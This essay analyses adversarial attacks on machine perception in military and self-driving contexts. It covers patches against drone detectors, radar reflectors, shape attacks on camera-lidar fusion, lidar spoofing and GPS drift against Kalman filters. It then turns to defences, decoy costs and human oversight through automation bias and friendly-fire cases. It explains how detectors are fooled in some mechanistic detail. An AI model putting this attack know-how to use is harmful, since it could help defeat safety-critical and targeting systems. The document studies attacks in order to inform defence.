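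Distance helped much more. The team designed patches with full knowledge of the three target detectors, then drove a Jeep with printed copies attached around a remote property while a drone filmed it from up to 400 feet (120 metres). Patches added digitally cut detection almost to zero. In the real footage, the printed patches interfered with the detectors only below about 100 feet, because above that the camera could not resolve the pattern.

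Zhang and colleagues conclude that a patch might have to be as big as a football field to work against distant surveillance aircraft. But the size needed depends on how many pixels the target fills, and a longer lens would make both the vehicle and the patch clear again. They also calculate that a patch that works 99 percent of the time would still let the detector identify a moving vehicle once every 3.3 seconds. That is correct at 30 frames a second if each frame is an independent trial. Neighbouring frames look almost the same, though, so the detector would probably miss the vehicle for many frames in a row, and the vehicle could stay hidden for longer than 3.3 seconds.

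The radar test went further by including the defender's response. The team simulated small metal corner reflectors on vehicles in radar images, and a detector's score for finding and identifying the vehicles fell from 57 to 32 percent. After they retrained it on images with reflectors, it scored 56 percent. The reflectors also make bright spots that attract attention, so using them to hide something may be worse than doing nothing.

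Zhang and colleagues compare this to the electronic warfare of the Second World War, when the side that first noticed a failure and replaced the equipment had the advantage. They expect software updates to take hours once the defender knows about an attack, but noticing it may depend on luck. They studied only attempts to hide things and left decoys for later work.

The US military has since tried to find out how much of the laboratory work matters in the field. DARPA's GARD programme, announced in 2019 to develop defences against deception, produced theory and public test software. Its successor in this area, SABER, sends red teams (people who play the opponent) against autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft that could enter service within a few years. DARPA says on its programme page, *SABER*, that nobody has demonstrated the known attacks in operational settings and that the risks remain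 "largely unknown". DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) gives 6 May 2025 as the deadline for proposals, and SABER is to run for 24 months, so the programme can hardly finish before the middle of 2027.

An older DARPA trial suggests that simple tricks may be enough to fool machine perception. Paul Scharre's *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) retells an official's account of eight Marines who tried to reach a robot sensor undetected, after engineers had spent days training it on them walking around. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed as a fir tree. All eight reached the sensor undetected. This is an anecdote about a prototype, but the Marines succeeded without calculating a gradient, simply by moving or looking unlike anything in the training data.

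### Tyres on the bombers

In the late summer of 2023, satellite images showed car tyres on the wings and bodies of Russian strategic bombers. Observers first guessed that the tyres protected the aircraft against small drones or hid their heat. In September 2024 TWZ reported that Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, had said that many computer-vision models have difficulty recognising an aircraft with tyres on its wings. She gave no figures, and was using the case to illustrate a shortage of suitable training data. The Russians may instead have wanted to confuse missiles that compare the camera's view with a stored picture, a method that does not require a learned model.

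People could still see the bombers plainly in satellite images despite the tyres. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked several Russian air bases with drones launched from trucks, and its videos show hits on bombers with tyres on their wings. We can learn little about machine vision from these hits, because human pilots steered the drones with some help from software. Russia has also painted the outlines of aircraft on its airfields, again with no published evidence that a machine mistook one for a real aircraft.

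The evidence for ordinary decoys is better. In August 2022 the Washington Post reported that wooden copies of American rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles, but those copies had fooled human drone operators. No public case yet shows a calculated pattern defeating a learned model in combat, though neither side would have much reason to announce one.

### What an exit would have to change

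Calling the race unwinnable is therefore too strong. The defender is losing in the laboratory, and no affordable increase in computing power will change that. But the theorems do not cover real pictures, and the attacker's advantage was much smaller in the few field tests. The evidence supports a cycle like the one between radar and jamming, in which the attacker finds a pattern, the defender retrains, and the attacker looks for another, with both sides adjusting what they already have.

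Stealth and the fibre-optic drone removed the signal that the rival had been exploiting. In machine perception, the attacker changes how the target looks to a single learned model. A similar way out would have to make the decision depend on something the attacker can't change with new paint or a fresh calculation, so that the attacker would have to build or operate its forces differently.

Machine perception has three possible ways out of this contest. With sensor fusion, the attacker would have to deceive a radar or a heat sensor as well as a camera. Human judgment adds a viewer whose errors nobody can calculate in advance. Non-learned components apply constraints that engineers have written, such as the rule that an object four metres long cannot be a bomber, whatever label the model gives it.

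## Does combining several sensors stop deception?

Sensor fusion combines the outputs or raw data of several sensors into one judgment about what is there. Paint that fools a camera's model does little to hide a truck's heat or radar echo. But fusion fails if the attacker can deceive every sensor with one object, or if one deceived sensor can outweigh the others.

Most published tests are on self-driving cars, which carry cameras and often radar and lidar (the laser counterpart of radar).

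### Three ways to combine sensors

A system can combine data from its sensors before, during or after recognition. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a review of 48 studies of attacks on car perception, describes early fusion, which joins the raw data before recognition. The computer projects each lidar point onto the camera image, so the model receives the colour and distance of the same spot together. This requires knowing exactly where the two sensors sit. An attacker can alter what either sensor records, or make the two records disagree about where an object is.

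Most current models for cars combine learned features instead, as Cheng, Choi and colleagues explain in *Fusion is Not Enough* (2023). One network turns the camera image into numbers, another does the same for the lidar points, and further layers use both sets to find objects. Engineers usually train these parts together, which makes the model more accurate. But a pattern that changes the numbers from the camera also changes what the shared layers receive, even if the lidar data are perfect.

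Each sensor can also have its own complete detector, with a rule that merges the separate lists of objects. According to *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021), two open-source driving systems, Baidu Apollo and Autoware.AI, work this way. Such rules are easy to inspect, but an attacker can target them directly. A common rule treats two detectors' boxes as the same object if their overlap is a large enough share of the total area they cover. If the required share is one half, two aligned boxes of equal size stop matching once one shifts sideways by more than a third of its width. An attacker can therefore prevent a match by pushing the boxes apart, while leaving both detections intact.

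### Three sensors and a vote

Suppose that three sensors look at the same spot. Each detects a real target 90 percent of the time and reports a target that isn't there 5 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. The system may require one, two or all three of them to report a target before it does so itself. If it requires at least two, the chance of detecting a real target is

3 × 0.9² × 0.1 + 0.9³ = 0.972

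The table gives this figure for each rule, and also the result if an attacker blinds one sensor or makes it always report a target.

| Sensors that must agree | Detection | Detection with one sensor blinded | False alarms | False alarms with one sensor always reporting a target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | 99.9% | 99% | 14.3% | 100% |
| Two | 97.2% | 81% | 0.7% | 9.8% |
| Three | 72.9% | 0% | 0.01% | 0.25% |

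If a report from any one of three sensors is enough, blinding one hardly matters, but a decoy only has to fool one. If all three must agree, a decoy has to fool all of them, but an attacker can hide a real vehicle by defeating one. Requiring two reports is a compromise, but blinding one sensor still raises the share of missed targets from 2.8 to 19 percent, and a sensor that always reports a target multiplies false alarms by thirteen.

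How many sensors should have to agree depends on what the defender does with a report. If a drone searches 1,000 places and 10 of them hold real vehicles, accepting a report from any one sensor finds practically all 10, along with about 141 false targets. Requiring two sensors to agree finds 9.7 on average, with about 7 false targets. The longer list might be acceptable if a person only has to check each place again, but not if the defender fires a missile at each one.

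### When the sensors fail together

It is optimistic to assume that sensors miss targets independently, because fog weakens both a camera's picture and a lidar's returns, and a hill blocks every sensor on the same side of it. Suppose that half of each sensor's misses come from a cause that affects all three sensors at once, and the other half are independent. Each sensor still detects 90 percent of targets, so testing them one at a time would not reveal the shared cause. But the rule that accepts any one report now misses 50 targets in 1,000 instead of one, and the rule that requires two reports detects 94.2 percent instead of 97.2.

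An attacker tries to create such a shared cause on purpose. Cao and colleagues did this by changing objects' shapes, because shape affects both the camera image and the pattern of lidar returns, while paint barely affects the lidar. They calculated small changes to a traffic cone, a bench and a toy car big enough for a child to sit in. They then digitally inserted each altered object into 100 recorded street scenes in which the systems had always detected the ordinary version.

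The camera and lidar detectors both missed the altered object in 91 to 100 percent of the scenes, depending on the object and the models. In those scenes, even a system that needs only one detector to report an object would have missed it. Random changes of about the same size to the cone's shape made both detectors miss it in only 8 percent of scenes. An object designed to fool one pair of detectors also fooled other pairs about three quarters of the time.

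The physical tests were more limited. The researchers put a printed cone, about one seventh of full size, in front of a real camera and lidar, and both detectors missed it at 18 of 20 positions. They tested only the lidar at full size because they later lost access to the vehicle. That test used a 75-centimetre cube and an older Apollo model, which detected the ordinary cube in 84 of 99 frames and the altered one in 1 of 108. In a simulator, a car running Apollo hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit the ordinary one.

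These attacks assume full knowledge of the detectors, and Cao and colleagues tested them only against systems that use rules to merge the detectors' final decisions. Unlike a stealth aircraft, which nearly vanishes from a radar screen, the altered objects still reflected laser light back to the lidar, but the learned models misread it. Better software might therefore have found the objects with the same sensors.

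### How one sensor can spoil the rest

Cheng and colleagues placed a calculated pattern on a target vehicle in the camera images of recorded scenes and left the lidar data untouched. They tested six models that combine data from the two sensors before the final decision. The models score each object from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted any score above 0.3 as a detection. The target's average score fell from 0.728 to 0.156. For a comparison model that used only cameras, it fell from 0.955 to 0.095, so the clean lidar data made little difference.

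A detector that used lidar alone would have been unaffected, because its input had not changed. Adding a camera therefore made the detector vulnerable to the attack. This is the clearest evidence that joint training can restore a single point of failure in a system with several sensors.

The damage also depends on the design of the network. A pattern on the road in front of the car cut the overall detection score of two of the six models by 57 and 38 percent, and hardly affected the other four. The two vulnerable models processed the picture with a transformer, a type of network that relates distant parts to each other. When the researchers retrained one of them with an older type of network that processes small neighbourhoods of the picture, the sensitive areas shrank mostly to the objects. This change would help against a pattern on the road, but not against one on the target.

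Distance protected the models, as it did in RAND's tests with a drone and a Jeep. A three-by-five-metre pattern on the road cut the detection score by 71 percent from 8.5 metres away, but by less than 1 percent from 10 metres. On a vehicle, a one-metre square still worked at 15 metres, but a half-metre square did not. Cheng and colleagues also photographed a printed pattern on a real road with three people standing near it, then replaced the camera images in 30 recorded frames with these photographs. The people's average score fell from 0.672 to 0.217. No car drove past the pattern, and the lidar data came from the original recording.

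The reverse attack deceives only the lidar. Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues studied this in *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021). Their attacker knows nothing about the model and uses a laser to add false points to the lidar's data. When the points appeared at an arbitrary place, the camera images showed no object there, and three of four fusion models generally accepted the false object less than 5 percent of the time. The fourth accepted it more often, but nearly 40 percent of that model's detections were false even without an attack.

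Fusion stopped the crude version of the attack but failed when the false points lay on the same line of sight as a real car. A single camera, like a single infrared sensor, measures direction but not distance, so its image of the real car seemed to confirm a false one several metres nearer or further away. All eight detection systems in the study were vulnerable, including the five that combined camera and lidar.

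For target cars 15 to 40 metres away, the attack could create a false car in nearly 100 percent of cases. That figure overstates what an attacker could achieve on the road. The simulation tried more than 75 million cases and counted a car as vulnerable if at least one combination of false points and distance worked, but a real attacker would have to pick a combination in advance. The team's laser equipment also worked only while it and the lidar stood still. However, when the researchers fed altered recordings to Apollo, it detected a false car and braked hard.

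Checking several frames did not solve the problem either. The researchers moved the false points a little with each frame, as a real car would move, and a standard tracking program accepted eight of ten false positions in two seconds. It then predicted a collision about a second away.

### How a cautious average can go wrong

Vehicles also use sensor fusion to work out where they are. In *Drift with Devil*, Shen, Won and colleagues (2020) studied Apollo's positioning system, which combines satellite navigation with lidar and motion sensors. An attacker can send false GPS signals that are stronger than the real ones, but the other sensors should limit the effect.

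The system uses a Kalman filter, which predicts the car's position and then moves the prediction part of the way towards each new measurement. With one dimension, the fraction is

K = P / (P + R)

- K is the share of the difference between prediction and measurement that the filter accepts.
- P is the uncertainty of the prediction, as a variance in square metres.
- R is the uncertainty of the measurement, in the same unit.

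Suppose the prediction has a typical error of 10 centimetres and the GPS measurement has a typical error of 20 centimetres, so P is 0.01 and R is 0.04. K is then 0.2, and a GPS position that is false by 40 centimetres moves the estimate by 8 centimetres. If the prediction's typical error grows to 40 centimetres, K rises to 0.8 and the same false position moves the estimate by 32 centimetres.

The filter also rejects measurements that differ too much from its prediction. With a common threshold, it rejects anything more than 44 centimetres away in the confident case and 88 centimetres away in the uncertain one. An attacker who starts while the filter is uncertain can therefore pull the estimate further with each false measurement. Eventually the estimate is so far off that the filter rejects the correct lidar positions.

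Fusion worked most of the time. Even the most effective attacks that Shen and colleagues could find moved the car's estimated position by less than 50 centimetres in 71 percent of cases, and it takes about 90 centimetres to put a car off the road. But the remaining cases included runaway errors of more than two metres. An attacker who waited for such moments, and had two minutes to attack, could push the car off the road in at least 97 percent of attempts on each of six recorded drives. That figure assumes the best attack settings for each drive, and settings that the researchers chose in advance worked 84 percent of the time.

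In this case nobody had trained the sensors jointly, and the fusion rule used decades-old mathematics. The filter failed because it checked each sensor's readings against an estimate that the attacker had already shifted.

### Thermal cameras and radar

Recent attacks have begun to target thermal cameras and radar, which armed forces rely on more than lidar. An object's surface affects both its visible and thermal images, even though the two seem well suited to fusion because they involve different physics. The surface's colour helps determine how much sunlight it absorbs and so how warm it gets, and its material determines how strongly it radiates at a given temperature.

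*CDUPatch* (2025) uses the link between colour and heat to design one printed patch meant to defeat both visible and infrared detection. *MEC-Patch* (2026) builds a similar attack on differences in how well materials emit heat. Such patches cannot cool an engine, so they should work best where the detection models depend on fine surface detail, and worst on a hot vehicle on cold ground.

*Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* (2026) describes an attack that moves an object's infrared evidence away from its visible outline, and finds that current detectors are highly vulnerable to the mismatch. These detectors assume that the visible and infrared cameras show the same object in the same place, so misplaced evidence can do as much harm as missing evidence.

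*Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tests fusion by corrupting one sensor and leaving the other clean, for instance by adding false radar measurements or giving existing ones false distances. A sound system should then do no worse than the clean sensor would alone, a standard that Cheng and colleagues' six models failed to meet.

Other researchers now deceive several sensors at once. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) coordinates false signals to a camera and a lidar, and Khan and colleagues ran an entirely digital simulation of a similar attack that creates false objects in both. In a physical attack, the attacker would have to keep two devices aligned and synchronised on a moving target, which is much harder than placing one altered object by the road.

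All of these attacks work over metres or tens of metres, against models that the public can download. Military sensors often operate from kilometres away, and an opponent may never see the model. Military systems probably have the same kinds of vulnerabilities, but the success rates of these attacks don't carry over to them.

### What defenders have tried

The obvious defence is to check whether the sensors agree. The first problem is that sensors often disagree even when no one is deceiving them. In the voting example, the three sensors disagree 27 percent of the time when a target is present and 14 percent when there is none. A system that treated every disagreement as an attack would raise frequent false alarms, so it has to look for disagreement that persists or that normal errors cannot explain.

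Khan and colleagues go too far when they say that research lacks defences that check whether sensors agree. Hallyburton and colleagues describe one from 2021, called LIFE, which compares camera and lidar data in several ways. They argue that LIFE would miss their attack, because the false points agree with the camera picture and lie where LIFE makes few comparisons, but they did not run LIFE to check.

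Three defences that look for implausible lidar data were tested. The first accepted more than 99 percent of the false objects that had fooled the fusion models. The second, which examines the empty "shadow" that a real object leaves behind it in the lidar data, accepted 58 to 90 percent of them and wrongly rejected 64 to 97 percent of the real objects. The third accepted 90 percent of false objects in a test with a lidar-only model.

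Two cameras a metre apart seem to offer a better check, because they can measure distance in the same way as two infrared sensors. If the angle between their lines of sight is accurate to half a milliradian, the error at 35 metres is about 60 centimetres, so a false distance that is wrong by several metres should be noticeable. At 150 metres the error would be about 11 metres, and the cameras would have to be much further apart for the check to work.

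Even an imperfect check is useful because it changes what the attacker can gain. If the sensors disagree, the defender may not know which one to believe, but it knows something is wrong, as a radar crew does when it sees noise.

Training is the second defence. Cao and colleagues retrained a camera detector on altered objects, which lowered their attack's success rate against one pair of detectors from 100 to 69 percent. Smoothing the input worked about as well for another pair, lowering the rate to 66 percent. Neither test included an attacker who adapted to the defence.

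Engineers can also train the combined network to tolerate one bad sensor. In *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, Karren Yang and colleagues (2021) trained a network to detect the source that disagrees with the others and give it less weight. They reported gains of roughly 20 to 48 percent in object detection under attack, without a loss on clean data. This addresses the weakness that Cheng and colleagues exploited, but it assumes that only one source is false. That assumption fails for an object that deceives two sensors together, like the altered traffic cone. With only two sensors, the network also has no majority to compare against.

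### What a guarantee covers

*MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) offers a mathematical guarantee for models that use several sources of data. Like randomised smoothing, the method runs the model many times and takes the most common answer, but each run uses only a small random sample of the elements from each source, such as video frames or pixels. If the attacker has altered only a few elements, most samples contain none of them.

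Let q be the share of possible samples that contain no altered element. In the worst case, every other sample switches from the winning answer to the runner-up. The winner is still safe if

p₁ − p₂ ≥ 2 (1 − q)

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of samples that give the winning answer and the runner-up before the attack. Even if every sample gives the same answer, q has to be at least one half.

Wang and colleagues tested this on a model that recognises emotions from 108 video frames and 79,380 short pieces of sound. Each sample kept 5 frames and 1,000 pieces of sound. When the attacker could alter 8 elements of each source, the method guaranteed the right answer for more than 40 percent of recordings. At 10 elements, it guaranteed none. With only 100 samples per recording, the method needs a margin for chance, which raises the required q to about 59 percent. The guarantees disappear because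 the q given by the formula falls from 61 percent at 8 elements to 54 percent at 10.

They also tested a model that finds the road in a camera picture and a matching depth image, each with 465,750 pixels. With their sample sizes, q falls to one half when the attacker alters about 32 pixels in each image, fewer than a six-by-six patch contains.

If the attacker alters a whole camera picture, q is zero and the guarantee disappears, even though the other sensor is clean. The method therefore protects against small changes spread over all the sensors, but not against the complete loss of one, which is what fusion is mainly meant to survive. *COMMIT* (2024), by Huang, Chu and colleagues, gives guarantees for camera and lidar together when an object turns or shifts within set limits, but not when an attacker uses a calculated shape or pattern.

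### What a convincing decoy costs

Missile designers used a simple form of fusion long before learned models. Early heat-seeking missiles followed the brightest source, so a flare could draw them off. The Soviet Igla, a shoulder-fired missile that entered service in the early 1980s, compares two infrared bands.

If both are treated as perfect radiators, a flare at 2,300 kelvins emits about 5.5 times as much radiation at a wavelength of 2 micrometres as at 4, while engine parts at 900 kelvins emit about 0.6 times as much. A bigger flare is brighter in both bands but has the same ratio, so more power doesn't help the aircraft against a sensor that compares the two. This resembles an exit from the contest over brightness, but by the test for an exit it is only an adjustment, because chemists then developed flares with a more aircraft-like ratio, and aircraft could often drop them from the dispensers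 they already had.

On the ground, a rough imitation of a vehicle in three kinds of sensor is surprisingly cheap. Wood or inflated fabric supplies the visible shape. For radar, three metal plates at right angles form a corner reflector with a cross section of

σ = 4π a⁴ / (3λ²)

where a is the length of the inner edges. With edges of 30 centimetres and a wavelength of 3, σ is about 38 square metres, more than seven times that of the conventional aircraft in the earlier worked example. For heat, a square metre at 60°C in surroundings at 15°C radiates about 300 watts more than it absorbs and loses a similar amount or more to the air, which a small heater can supply.

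Decoy prices vary with quality. In 2023 CNN reported that the Ukrainian steel company Metinvest could build a copy of an American howitzer for less than $1,000. The Czech company Inflatech told reporters the same year that its inflatable tanks and rocket launchers cost between $10,000 and $100,000 and also deceive thermal cameras and radar. Even a $100,000 decoy costs much less than a cruise missile. But it costs more than an attack drone such as the Russian Lancet, often priced at around $35,000, so losing the decoy to a Lancet makes less financial sense unless it also saves a real launcher.

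These makers have an interest in claiming success, and a decoy that fools a simple radar may not fool a better one. A radar that forms a detailed image would show the decoy as one bright corner, whereas a truck has dozens of smaller reflections. A sharp thermal camera would show whether the decoy had warm wheels and a hot exhaust in the right places. A decoy that drives costs even more because it needs an engine. The American MALD, a small jet-powered decoy that imitates an aircraft on radar, cost roughly $300,000 in the mid-2010s, and adding a matching heat signature would raise that price.

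Combining sensors that rely on different physics forces the attacker to spend more if the defender requires the sensors to agree and each can resolve enough detail to expose a cheap copy. When the target is a parked vehicle, this is hard to call a way out, because the attacker can fit a decoy with a heater and a metal corner reflector, or hide the real vehicle under an existing camouflage net that works against visible light, heat and radar. If the target is a force that has to move and transmit, the attacker may need decoys nearly as complex as the vehicles they copy, which comes closer to meeting the second condition, the need for a different kind of system.

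The defender gets this advantage only if a false signal in one sensor cannot change how the system interprets the others. Using a separate detector for each sensor achieves that, but it is usually less accurate when no one is attacking, because weak evidence from two sensors may be convincing only in combination. A defender with enough computing power could also run a network that combines the sensors' data, and check again when only the separate lidar or radar detector reports a target.

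## Can human judgment catch what the machine gets wrong?

The main argument for having people check what the software reports is that their mistakes differ from a learned model's. A pattern that defeats the model usually leaves a truck looking like a truck to a person, so an attack designed against the model will probably not work on people too. People also use context, so an analyst who knows that a tank unit has run out of fuel will doubt a report that its tanks are 200 kilometres away. And a person can doubt the scene itself, for instance because twelve rocket launchers in a neat row on open ground look too easy a target.

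How well people catch the machine's errors depends on what the army asks them to do. An analyst may identify the target from the raw picture without seeing the software's answer, or may check a label the software has already attached. A commander then decides whether to act, which also depends on who else is nearby and what the rules of engagement allow. If the commander never looks at the picture, the approval adds no evidence about what the target is.

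Checking labels also doesn't catch targets the software misses. If a patch hides a truck from the model, the analyst has no label to check, and somebody has to search the raw pictures to find the truck.

### Altered images and the human eye

An attacker who wants to fool people as well as machines can design an alteration against many networks at once and hope that it also works on people. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested this on 38 people in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. They altered photographs so that ten networks would mistake a cat for a dog, a spider for a snake or broccoli for cabbage, or the reverse. Some networks received the picture blurred towards its edges, as the eye does. No pixel value changed by more than 32/255 of its range, four times the limit in the usual CIFAR-10 test. Each picture appeared for about a fifteenth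 of a second, followed by a series of random patterns.

The control pictures carried the same alteration upside down, which should make a picture about as hard to see but barely affects networks. If the alteration only made the pictures harder to see, people should have done equally badly on both. But 22 of 35 people did worse on the altered pictures of cats and dogs than on the controls, as did 16 of 24 on spiders and snakes and 23 of 32 on vegetables. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports, for what appears to be the same experiment, that people's error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher on the altered pictures.

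Veerabadran and colleagues then removed the time limit and used much smaller alterations. In one experiment, 389 participants saw two versions of the same photograph, each altered towards a different class. They had to say, for example, which of two pictures of an omelette looked more like a cat. Someone unaffected by the alterations would choose the picture altered towards a cat half the time.

| Test | Effect on people | Effect on networks that the attacker had not used |
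| --- | --- | --- |
| Brief view, changes of up to 32/255 | 4 to 9 points more errors than with the control | The attack worked 57% to 89% of the time |
| Unlimited view of two versions, changes of up to 2/255 | 52% chose the attacker's version | 85.3% chose the attacker's version |

In the second test, the alteration moved people 2 points from chance and the network 35 points. Alterations of up to 16/255 affected people somewhat more, but the question they were asked was close to meaningless, since neither picture showed a cat. When participants only had to name the object in a single altered picture, they made relatively few errors. The stronger alteration from the first test caused some errors even without a time limit. Fifty people confused cats and dogs in 13.5 percent of altered pictures and 8.9 percent of controls, perhaps because the alteration covered details they needed.

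An attacker therefore shouldn't expect a faint pattern to fool an analyst who has time to look. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that people with more time may be more robust because later stages of the brain's visual system feed information back to earlier ones. Alternatively, people may have weaknesses that attacks designed on these networks don't exploit. Neither study used pictures of distant vehicles only a few pixels wide, where there is less visible detail of the real object to outweigh the pattern.

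It would also help if analysts could tell in advance which images the software will misclassify. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019) reports that people could often guess what label a machine had given to a strange image. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) found that people's agreement with the machine fell to nearly chance once the researchers controlled the choice of images and answer options. If the second result is right, people are poor at predicting the software's mistakes but also unlikely to repeat them.

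### A second model as the checker

A second model is much cheaper than an analyst and doesn't get tired, but it is more likely than the analyst to repeat the first model's mistake. Elsayed and colleagues tested their attack on two networks they had not used to design it, one of which had been through adversarial training, and it still worked more than half the time. An attacker can improve the odds by designing the pattern on several models, since an image that fools five networks is more likely to fool a sixth.

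General-purpose models also share mistakes when nobody is attacking them. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the answers of several hundred language models to standard test questions. On one set of questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. The larger and more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when different companies built them. These were written questions, so the figure doesn't apply directly to pictures of tanks, but it is a reason to test two models for shared mistakes before treating the second as an independent check on the first.

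### How people use the machine's advice

People may stop judging independently once they have seen the software's answer. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for relying on a machine more than its accuracy justifies, and "algorithm aversion" for rejecting a machine that deserves trust. Automation bias played a part when American Patriot air-defence missile crews shot down allied aircraft in 2003.

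*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants judged whether ten aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, with 10 or 7 seconds per aircraft. In most rounds they then received advice from what they were told was an AI program or a human analyst, and could change their answer. After advice from the AI, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer 20 percent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 percent among people with slightly more background and fell to 16 percent among those with the most.

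Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. That is plausible, but their measure counts changed answers without separating good changes from bad ones. Participants got an average of only 2.65 out of five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice.

In a newer experiment, reported in *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) examined responses to good and bad advice separately. They gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. When the AI's advice was wrong, the cadets changed their answer to follow it in an estimated 8.3 percent of cases and the civilians in 18.2 percent. These estimates come from the easier rounds, in which participants could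 check the advice against the picture, and adjust for age, sex, knowledge of AI and skill in the practice rounds.

They probably understate how persuasive the advice was, because wrong advice can only mislead someone who starts with the right answer. The cadets were right in 77 percent of practice rounds and the civilians in 52 percent. If each group started out as accurate in these rounds as in practice, bad advice led the cadets to abandon about 11 percent of their right answers and the civilians about 35 percent.

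Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of rounds, but this figure seems to overstate their distrust. The cadets played 1,180 easier rounds, and a random draw would give them AI advice in about 524 of these. The 45 percent is a share of 516 rounds, a total that seems to include nearly every round with AI advice, even those in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right and kept that answer would then count as having rejected correct advice. Kahn and colleagues concede that people may have kept their answers because they were confident in themselves.

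The cadets followed advice nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested. The researchers made the advice right or wrong at random, so the description was unrelated to its accuracy. Kahn and colleagues see the difference as well-calibrated trust, which it might be in a real army, but in the experiment the description alone changed the cadets' behaviour.

More accurate software can make people worse at checking it. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more of these errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. An analyst who has approved 200 correct labels in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong.

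Cadets sorting drawings of aircraft are very different from analysts working with real imagery, and there is much less public evidence about the analysts. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps could correctly identify a tank 84 percent of the time, while Maven, the American targeting software, managed about 60 percent, and less than 30 percent in snow. Maven has probably improved since then. Its clearest advantage even at the time was speed. According to Kahn and colleagues, twenty people in the corps using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. In the 2026 war against Iran, Maven reportedly brought information to senior commanders in minutes rather than hours or days.

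Much of that saving must come from passing data around faster, which doesn't reduce accuracy. But if twenty people handle as many targets as 2,000 once did, each has far less time to look at each picture.

### People deceived without any learned model

During the 1999 war over Kosovo, Serbian troops built fake artillery from logs and old truck wheels, and a fake missile launcher from the metal-lined paper used for milk cartons. They protected one important bridge by stretching plastic sheeting across the river nearby, and NATO aircraft bombed the sheeting several times. The pilots usually stayed above 15,000 feet (4,600 metres), out of reach of most guns and small missiles, and picked targets by eye and with targeting cameras.

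At the end of the war, American commanders said that NATO had destroyed about 120 tanks. A NATO assessment that September lowered this to 93, although its investigators had found only 26 wrecked tanks and self-propelled guns. In 2000 Newsweek reported that an earlier American count had found just 14 tanks, which NATO disputed. Nobody knows how much of the gap decoys caused. The Serbs also towed wrecks away, and some pilots probably reported the same tank twice. No learned model was involved, and the people who were fooled had context, training and the freedom to doubt what they saw.

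While fighting Iranian gunboats on 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. A naval analyst told the American Homefront Project (2025) that the crew thought they were watching an F-14 fighter descend to attack them, and added that a screen can be deceptive. But the Navy's investigation found that recordings from Aegis, the ship's combat system, showed the aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian code, while crew members told the captain that it was descending.

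Aegis showed the right data about the airliner but left the crew to work out what the aircraft was, so Kahn and colleagues go a little too far when they write that Aegis correctly identified it and the crew overrode it. Aegis also made the crew's task harder than necessary. Its large displays didn't show altitude, so the crew had to read it from a small screen and work out for themselves whether it was rising. Still, the crew, under stress, would have done better to trust the machine's data.

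The crew of USS Gettysburg had the opposite problem in the early hours of 22 December 2024. The cruiser was protecting the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea after hours of attacks by the Houthis, an armed group that controls much of Yemen. The cruiser's crew mistook two American F/A-18s returning to the carrier for Houthi cruise missiles and fired at both. The first jet's crew ejected before the missile struck. CBS News' *Intense operations against Houthis played into Truman Strike Group accidents, Navy finds* reports that the second missile passed "one to two plane lengths" behind its target and that the lost aircraft cost an estimated $67 million.

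Electronics and people both failed in the shootdown. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* lists the faults, drawing on the Navy's investigation. The system that identifies friendly aircraft kept breaking down, and so did Link 16, the network the ships and jets use to share their positions. The cruiser had reduced its radar coverage to land a helicopter, and the radar aircraft overhead also had problems. The Navy later found that the identification fault also affected other ships, and spent more than $55 million correcting defects in Aegis.

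USS Gettysburg's faulty equipment might not have led it to fire on friendly jets if the crew had known about the faults. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* reports that the sailors did not clearly know which identification functions were working. They also believed that all the carrier's aircraft had landed, so they had no reason to expect friendly jets. According to Marine Corps Times' *five minutes of chaos how the navy shot down its own jet* (2025), someone in the air called "Stop shooting at us", but the strike group's battle watch captain did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes.

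The investigators held the cruiser's captain responsible because the information available to him, taken as a whole, did not justify firing. In a statement quoted by Janes, the Navy also blamed too little joint training and a "lack of forceful backup" aboard the ship, meaning that nobody challenged the captain firmly enough. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group. TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser* describes the Gettysburg's version of Aegis as one of the most modern in service, with far better sensor fusion than the Vincennes had.

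Much less is known about the three American F-15Es shot down over Kuwait at about seven in the morning on 2 March 2026. JNS's *Kuwait shot US pilots down in 'apparent friendly fire,' American military says* quotes US Central Command as saying that Kuwaiti air defences shot them down by mistake during an Iranian attack, and that all six crew ejected safely. Iranian fire brought down two crewed American jets in the whole main phase of the war, one fewer than friendly fire did that morning.

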